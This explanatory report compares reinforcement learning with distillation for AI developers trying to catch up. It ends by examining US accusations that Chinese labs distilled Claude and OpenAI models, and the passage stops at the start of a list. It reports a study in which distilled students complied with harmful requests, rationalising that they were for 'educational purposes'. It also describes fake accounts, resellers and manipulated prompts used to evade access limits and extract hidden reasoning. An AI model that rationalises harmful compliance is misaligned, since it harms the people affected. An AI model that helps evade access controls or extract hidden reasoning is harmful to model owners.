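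The choice of RL method made little difference in a test by Yue and colleagues. For six methods, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, they measured how far the trained model's pass@1 fell below the base model's pass@256. On new problems of the kind used in training, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for every method. The published improvements to GRPO may save compute and prevent failed runs, but in this test none brought the trained model's accuracy in one attempt close to what the base model could reach in 256.

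Distillation, unlike RL, widened the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek's 7B student beat its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every value of k, so the traces had taught it to solve problems that the base model missed even with many tries. When Yue and colleagues tested DeepCoder-14B, which was trained with RL from a distilled model, the distilled model caught up with it at high k, just as ordinary base models had. RL had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

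### Replies to Yue and colleagues

These experiments used fairly small RL runs. The comparison of six methods used 2,000 training problems and limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can when training follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems. This could plausibly work because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If practice on easier problems raises the model's chance of solving a hard one from 1% to 10%, the share of 16-answer groups that are all wrong falls from 85% to 19%.

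Longer runs keep raising scores. Ettinger and colleagues improved their model with an extra 21 days of RL, and MiniMax gained two to three points in mathematics and programming by raising M1's answer limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens during training. Neither result settles the dispute over whether longer training lets a model solve problems that were previously out of reach, because both developers report average accuracy, which doesn't show this.

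Contaminated training data is another complication. Ettinger and colleagues note that if a model has seen the test questions before RL, rewarding it at random can work as well as rewarding correct answers. They therefore released base models with fully public training data, and RL problems that they had checked against that data. A base model that had memorised answers would also score well at high k, and most of the base models that Yue and colleagues used were Qwen models with undisclosed training data. But Yue's team also used programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, many of them probably too recent to be in the pretraining text, so contamination is unlikely to explain all of their results.

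A 2026 workshop paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, partly agrees with Yue and colleagues. According to *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, RL is better at improving a model's success on a single try, while distillation more efficiently expands the set of problems it can solve in several tries. This is because SFT on a teacher's traces heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to any of the teacher's approaches, so the student learns to cover them all. RL gives the same reward for every correct answer, so a model can drop all but one approach without losing reward.

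Some of the benefit must come from the teacher's knowledge, not only from the loss function. On-policy distillation also lets a student drop some of the teacher's approaches, yet Alibaba found that it increased the share of problems its student solved in 64 tries. The claim about single tries doesn't always hold either. In DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, distillation beat RL by almost 26 points in average accuracy on AIME. The result presumably depends on the strength of the teacher and the amount of compute used for RL.

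On the current evidence, RL on the scale most followers can afford mainly makes a model more reliable. This helps a lot in practice, particularly for agents. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, compared with 82% for one that gets each step right 99% of the time. The dispute also explains why so many developers combine the two routes, using a teacher's traces to widen what the model can do and then RL to make it do so consistently. The workshop paper treats the distilled model's success over many tries as a guide to how much later RL could improve it. Epoch AI likewise expects followers to need their own RL and practice environments, however good the traces are.

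### Why copying a method is not free

Even with a complete recipe, a follower still needs time to train the model. Olmo 3.1 took 77 days, 56 for the first model and 21 for the extra RL, even though the team had already worked out the recipe on smaller models. That fits Epoch AI's guess of three months for a new run.

Training settings also have to suit the base model. There is little theory to predict which values will work well, so Ettinger and colleagues repeated each stage of post-training with different ones. For supervised fine-tuning alone, they tried four learning rates in parallel, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. The four runs used about 37,000 chip-hours, four times as much as a single run.

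MiniMax ran into problems that published recipes could not have covered, because they came from its unusual network design. At first the model's rewards didn't rise during RL. The company found that its training and generation programs gave noticeably different probabilities for the same token, and fixed this by calculating the network's final layer at higher precision. The default optimiser settings in verl, the open RL framework, could also keep training from converging. Later, as MiniMax allowed longer answers, some ended in gibberish, and the company had to change the loss and stop generation early when the model began repeating itself.

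The price of a final run doesn't include any of this work. The M1 run accounts for about 0.3% of the $180 million that MiniMax spent on compute in the first three quarters of 2025. Final runs made up a small share of R&D compute at both MiniMax and Z.ai, which Epoch AI takes as evidence that followers who copy still have to search for what works. But some of MiniMax's experiments went into inventing CISPO and a new network design, so a company that only copied might need fewer.

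A project that starts from an existing model and teacher can still use more compute on experiments than on its final training run. *OpenThoughts-Agent* ran more than 100 experiments, each taking 160 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, for a total of at least 16,000 GPU-hours. The final run used ten times as much data and a model four times as large, so it took around 6,400 GPU-hours if it made the same number of passes through the data.

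The academics who built RoseTTAFold, Epoch AI's example of fast copying, also failed to match the original, AlphaFold 2. They knew from the start that AlphaFold 2 used attention (the Transformer's core mechanism), started from sets of related protein sequences and predicted the structure in a single network. They didn't know the detailed design, the loss function or the training techniques, which DeepMind published only on the day RoseTTAFold came out. They trained on 64 chips for four weeks, using about half of AlphaFold 2's compute by Epoch AI's estimate. After seven months of work, their program's score was still about twice as far from perfect as AlphaFold 2's.

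The leader also learns from followers. Its researchers can read every recipe a follower publishes, and researchers trained at universities with little compute often take jobs at companies with a lot of it. In MiniMax's tests, CISPO matched DAPO with half as many training steps. A leader without an equally good method could use CISPO to get more from its much larger RL budget.

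## What distillation fails to transfer

A student can come close to its teacher on the kinds of problems in its training data and still fall far short elsewhere. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" showed this in 2023 with models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Training on reasoning traces has since removed some of the limits the paper found, but not all.

### Style without knowledge

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that they had nearly caught up. Vicuna's developers claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by training student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, many of them from conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online.

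Crowd workers who compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. Standard tests gave very different results. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | 7B student | 13B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT's answers | 10 | 15 |
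| 6,000 similar questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad mix made both student models worse. Training on the targeted questions closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one.

The crowd workers missed this because the students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81% of the time. One student was asked how one RL method improves on another and gave a confident, well-organised answer in which every point was wrong.

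Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which uses about a thousand times as much text as their imitation data. In their tests, using a larger base model helped far more than adding more ChatGPT output. Fine-tuning on answers that contain facts the student model doesn't know may also teach it to guess.

### What reasoning traces changed

Reasoning traces teach a student model how to work through problems much better than they teach it facts. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with traces and worked solutions from Qwen3-32B. For comparison, it also trained them on the same solutions without the traces, on human-written solutions of mixed quality, and on traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table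 gives the results for Qwen3-14B-Base.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics with traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics without traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Countdown with traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |
| Human-written mathematics solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

The student that trained only on mathematics traces also got much better at programming and science. Even the Countdown traces, which contain only simple arithmetic, helped on all three tests. The student had apparently learned general habits such as checking a result and backing out of a failed attempt. So the 2023 finding that students improve only on tasks like those in their training data doesn't hold for reasoning, at least when the base model is strong.

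Some earlier reports of poor transfer probably came from stopping training too soon. After one pass through the traces, the student model improved at mathematics but gained little on other reasoning tests and got worse at following instructions. With more training, its scores on several tests dipped and then rose above their starting point. For the same number of training steps, repeating a small set of examples also worked better than going through a larger set once. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000.

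### Small students and long traces

Very small students gain much less from traces. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One experiment compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size, and another compared solutions from a 72B teacher with those from a 3B teacher. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the Qwen2.5 students.

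| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap and place it at 3 billion parameters and below. The evidence for long traces fits that range, but the larger teacher clearly hurt only the 0.5B student. The difference was less than a point at 1.5B and disappeared at 3B.

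Long traces mostly changed how likely the students were to write words such as "wait" and "but", which suggests the students were copying the manner of careful reasoning. Prior knowledge helped, since a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than a general one. Mixing one long trace with every four short solutions also raised the 3B student's average, to 45.9.

Undertraining may be part of the problem, since these students made only two passes through their data, but Ren and colleagues' results suggest it isn't the whole problem. They trained four Qwen3 base models for eight passes through the same traces. The 4B, 8B and 14B models improved, the largest most of all, while the 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every test and kept writing overlong answers. Much more data may still help. DeepSeek's 1.5B student trained on over 100 times as many samples as Li's students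 and did far better on AIME than even Li's 3B students.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple and Oxford studied the choice of teacher more systematically in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned to match the teacher's token probabilities during pretraining, so the results apply most directly to developers with an open-weight teacher or one of their own. The researchers measured quality by cross-entropy, the average loss when a model predicts the next token of ordinary text.

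Whether distillation saves compute depends on who pays for the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, the total is roughly:

compute = 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The terms cover training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count because the rule is inaccurate for small models with long contexts.

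Suppose a 3B student trains on 100 billion tokens with a 10B teacher. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and running the teacher takes another 2 × 10^21. With the same total, the developer could have trained the student without distillation on about 211 billion tokens. Distillation therefore has to make each token more than twice as useful as it would be in ordinary training. If the developer also had to train the teacher on 200 billion tokens, the new total would be enough to train the student without distillation on about 880 billion tokens.

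In the study, distillation beat ordinary pretraining only when the student's training budget stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and when the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough compute, ordinary pretraining always caught up, and it produced the better model when a developer had to train a teacher for a single student. Followers meet both conditions because they have small budgets and someone else has paid for the teacher.

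A better teacher usually produced a better student up to a point, beyond which the student got worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this capacity gap to a difference in how much the teacher and student can learn, not to size alone. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy, and larger students could benefit from stronger teachers. Li and colleagues seem to show the same effect in very small students, though they trained on text instead of probabilities and measured mathematics scores.

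### Choosing a teacher

For trace distillation, the strongest model often isn't the best teacher even when the student is not especially small. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of reasoning traces, most of them with 31,600 examples and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. Three teachers answered the same questions:

| Teacher | Student's programming average after programming traces | Student's mathematics average after mathematics traces |
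|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 29.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.2 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.5 | 49.0 |

QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although R1 itself scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The ranking varied with the test, and students that learned mathematics from R1 scored 14.9% on programming, compared with 10.9% for those that learned it from QwQ.

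A benchmark measures how well a teacher solves problems, but a student also has to be able to reproduce the teacher's steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces could improve students with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters even when every final answer was wrong, and often helped more than correct human-written solutions. Paraphrasing the human solutions to resemble a model's writing made them more useful. One explanation is that students learn more easily from text close to what they would already generate. QwQ and the OpenThoughts student both come from Alibaba's Qwen family, which may have given QwQ an advantage over R1 as a teacher, but Guha and colleagues didn't test that.

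Checking answers also brought no benefit. Training on mathematics traces that GPT had verified gave an average score of 61.4%, compared with 64.8% for a random selection of the same size. Choosing questions from one or two good sources and collecting 16 answers to each question did help.

These results make access to the best closed model less important for a follower, as long as an open-weight teacher can solve the relevant problems. Guha and colleagues used QwQ to write 1.2 million examples and trained OpenThinker3-7B on them. It averaged 55.3% on 12 tests, against 42.9% for DeepSeek's distilled 7B student. The gap is partly due to their test setup. They measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reported 49.1%.

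### Factual knowledge

OpenThinker3-7B did worse than DeepSeek's student on only one of the 12 tests, the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 10.2% against 12.4%. Many of those questions depend on specialised knowledge, and training on a larger set of mathematics, programming and science traces evidently didn't provide it.

Distilled models can also have trouble using facts they already have. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked models what medical codes mean. DeepSeek-V3 answered 54.1% correctly and R1, its reasoning counterpart, 77.8%. When the researchers prompted both models to work down through the code system's chapters and categories, the gap shrank from about 24 points to 7.5. V3 evidently had much of the knowledge but didn't retrieve it without that prompt.

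Zhang and colleagues found that distilled models were often worse at recalling facts than other reasoning models, and sometimes worse than the ordinary models they had started from. The distilled models' traces contained phrases of self-correction, but the models didn't really abandon their wrong guesses. Student models had a similar problem in 2023, when they copied an expert's style but not its methods.

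A controlled experiment points to the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on obscure facts, then tested it on common facts that it had failed to recall in three attempts:

| Training method | Previously unrecalled facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| SFT on the correct answers | 1.0% |
| SFT on a fixed set of the model's own correct attempts | 2.4% |
| SFT on correct attempts, generated afresh throughout training | 9.6% |
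| GRPO | 10.1% |

Nearly all of the gain came from continuing to train the model on its own new outputs as it improved, which SFT on a teacher's traces doesn't do. On-policy distillation does, so it might avoid the problem, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment also didn't test ordinary distillation from another model, so the evidence against distilled models comes from comparing released models that differ in other ways too. Even GRPO recovered only a tenth of the missing facts.

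### Unfamiliar problems

The gains from traces can also depend on how closely a new problem resembles the training problems. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) used programs to test whether models can work out what would have happened under different conditions. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on traces from DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. They did well on problems like those in training and reasonably well when the programs were longer, but poorly when the problems had a new structure. The poor results could be due to the students' small size or to training data that covered only one kind of task.

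Government tests show a similar pattern in a much larger model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind the frontier. The table includes two tests that developers can't easily train for. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, requires a model to rewrite a program in another language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a version that only a few outsiders may have seen.

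| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and beat it in mathematics, but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the two unpublished tests. CAISI combined nine tests into one score for each model, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

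CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its comparison more trustworthy than one based on tests a developer selected itself. However, the comparison doesn't show that distillation caused the gap. A developer that trains hard on the skills behind popular benchmarks would get the same gap without a teacher model.

### Long agent tasks

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, fell further behind on long tasks. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their tests included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not gain full control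 in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20.

The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got through 17 steps on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, these completion rates would imply a success rate per step of about 93% for Kimi K3 and nearly 99% for the strongest model.

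Observers disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence for it. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind said the model's results seemed impossible to explain by distillation alone, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude but that this falls far short of fully explaining the model's performance, and expects the model to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. The cyber results fit that expectation, but they cover only one field.

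### A weak student or narrow data

Some of these failures come from the student and others from its training data. Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on identical data, so the 1.7B model's failure must come from the model itself. But a student's weakness depends only partly on its parameter count. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than Qwen3-14B but reasoned worse before training. Training on Countdown traces raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. A model learns to search and check from the game but learns hardly any mathematics, so it has to know the mathematics already.

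Other results change when only the data changes. When Ren and colleagues trained the same 14B model on programming traces instead of mathematics traces, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 55.1% to 66.9% and its AIME score fell from 66.0% to 60.3%. Changing the data also led to very different results from the same student model in the 2023 study and the *OpenThoughts-Agent* project. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its failures on long tasks are unlikely to be due to a lack of size.

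Training on narrow data can also make a student less safe. In the 2023 study, students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, which included its refusals. Ren and colleagues' students, trained only on mathematics, became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The reasoning traces seem to contribute, because training on the same problems without them did much less damage. After training on traces, models often produced a rationalisation for helping, for instance that the request was for educational purposes. Such rationalisations appeared in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training without traces and 6.3% before either kind of training.

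A follower with access to a suitable teacher can fix narrow data by collecting outputs on more subjects, but this does little for a student with weak pretraining.

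## The accusations that rivals' outputs were used as training data

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of models whose owners forbid it. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms do the same unless Anthropic gives permission, and the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

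Accusers can make three separate claims: that a company collected a rival's outputs, that it trained a model on them, and that this training caused the model's gains. A company might use Claude to write software without ever training on the results, or train on a rival's outputs and gain little. The published evidence is fairly strong for collection and mixed for training. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much the outputs contributed to any of the accused companies' main models.

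### The accusations and replies by date

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling from OpenAI's models, but gave no figures. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar accusation on Fox News.

DeepSeek gave its most detailed reply in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. According to the paper, the base model had trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek had not deliberately added text generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek conceded that many web pages contain answers from those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

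In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek again. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published evidence of organised campaigns that month, and that OpenAI described attempts to recreate its whole training pipeline. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most precise figures, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

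The US government added its own accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying its models through 28.8 million exchanges.

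The dispute grew after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation.

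China's Ministry of Commerce also denied that Chinese companies had distilled from American models and called distillation common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary from a Georgetown University research centre. Chinese officials took a softer line at a private meeting in Chengdu in July, where they told American officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

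Three more accusations followed in September. On the 8th, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their AI development.

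Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

On 30 September, OpenAI reported an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI reported 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity from more than 15,000 users in all.

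In November, Reuters reported that the use of US AI models to train Chinese ones had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. The Straits Times carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

### What Anthropic counted

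The next table gives Anthropic's figures by company. The daily averages are simple divisions, because the periods differ so much in length.

| Company | Report | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February | not given | over 13 million | – |
| Moonshot | February | not given | over 3.4 million | – |
| DeepSeek | February | not given | over 150,000 | – |
| Alibaba | September | May–July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
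| Moonshot | September | May–July 2026 | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. They may overlap with the 28.8 million from June, so adding the two could count some exchanges twice. Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies. It accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of secretly running a reseller to collect such transcripts.

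A single training example might combine dozens of exchanges, because an agent can make that many requests while working through a programming task. Some of the traffic also had other purposes. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its software for training models.

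Even so, the companies wouldn't have needed to keep much of this. DeepSeek trained its own distilled models on 800,000 samples, and s1 showed a large improvement from 1,000. If Alibaba turned one exchange in 200 into a usable example, it would have about 755,000.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Account records, published documents and tests of finished models answer different questions:

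| Evidence | Did the company collect outputs? | Did it train on them? | Did they cause the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account traffic | Strong evidence, if the attribution is right | Indirect evidence, from what the requests asked for | No evidence |
| Developers' own papers | Strong evidence | Strong evidence for the models described | Only if they compare models trained with and without the outputs |
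| A model that calls itself Claude | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence |
| Similar writing or reasoning | Weak to moderate evidence | Weak to moderate evidence | No evidence |
| Release dates | Can rule out some claims | Can rule out some claims | Can rule out some claims |

### Account traffic

Anthropic says it identified the companies behind the February campaigns from IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

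Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic hasn't published its logs. But an ordinary customer would be hard to mistake for MiniMax on all of these grounds at once. Anthropic's total is probably more reliable than its breakdown by company, because several companies used the same resellers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

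The American companies and agencies say the accused developers used fake accounts and resellers to get around access limits, and manipulated prompts to extract reasoning that users normally can't see.

OpenAI's evidence against Moonshot is thinner. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which describes a pattern without showing what happened to the outputs. OpenAI doesn't know whether all the operators were working together. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI didn't say how many users had links to Moonshot or how many attempts succeeded. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection. The main spike averaged about four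 requests per user, far less than the traffic Anthropic describes.

The contents of the requests give some evidence about training. Anthropic says that in February, DeepSeek was using Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which is the job of a reward model in RL. In June, Zhipu sent 770,609 exchanges in ten days through a system for cleaning up Claude's reasoning traces. It is hard to think of a reason to clean so many traces other than to prepare training data. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could see some of the training being set up.

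None of this shows which released models the data went into. A developer prepares many datasets and drops some after trial runs. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't explain how it knows which versions used the data.

### What developers have written themselves

The best evidence that outputs were used for training comes from researchers who describe their own work. In one of the papers Reuters found, from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. The team then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. It also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

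In April 2025, Alibaba researchers published a paper on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. A February 2026 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan describes a small model that learned to coordinate AI agents from plans written by GPT-4o.

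These papers contradict the Ministry of Commerce's denial, if that denial was meant to cover every Chinese company. But they are weak evidence of how Chinese companies train their best models, because they describe experiments, small models with narrow purposes, and further training of existing models. A company that trained its flagship model on Claude's outputs against Anthropic's terms would have good reason not to publish a paper about it.

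The documents also don't show that the Chinese government told companies to copy American models. A national policy from January 2026 encourages distillation in manufacturing, where factories need small, cheap models, but it doesn't specify whose models to distil. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese developers have recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. This suggests that at least some are unsure what they are allowed to do.

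Western developers have published similar admissions. Muennighoff and colleagues say they trained the first version of s1 on traces from Google's Gemini, a closed model. Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 for Inkling is a weaker parallel, because Moonshot had released that model for others to build on. That use didn't involve the false accounts or hidden collection that Anthropic alleges.

Outsiders can't verify DeepSeek's own account of how it trained R1. Journal reviewers can ask about training data without being able to inspect all of it. DeepSeek's denial is most convincing for reasoning traces. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's traces, so DeepSeek could not simply have bought a large set of the full ones. R1-Zero also learned to write long traces through RL without any from a teacher, and other teams have since reproduced the basic result with the same kind of training.

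However, DeepSeek's statement about web pages and e-books covers only the base model's pretraining. It leaves open whether outputs from GPT-4o or another American model were used in later training on ordinary tasks such as writing.

### Models that call themselves Claude

People who suspect distillation often point to models that introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. A student model can learn to call itself by its teacher's name if that name appears in some of the teacher's answers it trains on.

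A model can call itself ChatGPT or Claude even if its developer never deliberately collected outputs from either. People post conversations with AI models on forums, paste answers into articles and share datasets of them. A base model trained on enough of this text learns that AI assistants often give one of those names, and it may do the same unless the developer trains it to give a different one. A developer that did distil a rival's model can hide the most obvious sign by deleting the teacher's name from the training data.

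Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(E if it trained on Claude's outputs) / P(E if it didn't)

Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a company trained its model on outputs collected from Claude, and that 60% of models trained this way would sometimes call themselves Claude. If only 1% of other models would do so, seeing the company's model use the name raises the probability to 98%. But if text on the web leads 30% of other models to do it, the probability rises only to 67%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the second case is probably closer to the situation in 2026 than the first.

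### Similarity tests

In a similarity test, the tester gives the same prompts to the suspected student and several possible teachers, then compares the wording, structure, mistakes or reasoning in their answers. Alternatively, the tester trains a classifier to recognise which model wrote a passage, then checks which model it picks for the suspected student's text.

Text on the web also affects these tests, since a base model can learn a teacher model's characteristic phrases from it. Given DeepSeek's admission about its pretraining data, some resemblance between its models and OpenAI's would be expected even if its denial is true. Two models may also resemble each other because their developers bought data from the same supplier or trained on the same public dataset.

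Resemblance can also pass through several models. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's outputs, Inkling could have acquired some of Claude's traits through Kimi, even if Thinking Machines collected nothing from Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model. Composer 2 could inherit Claude's traits the same way. A classifier match between any of these models and Claude would not show how the resemblance arose.

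Three changes would make a test more informative:

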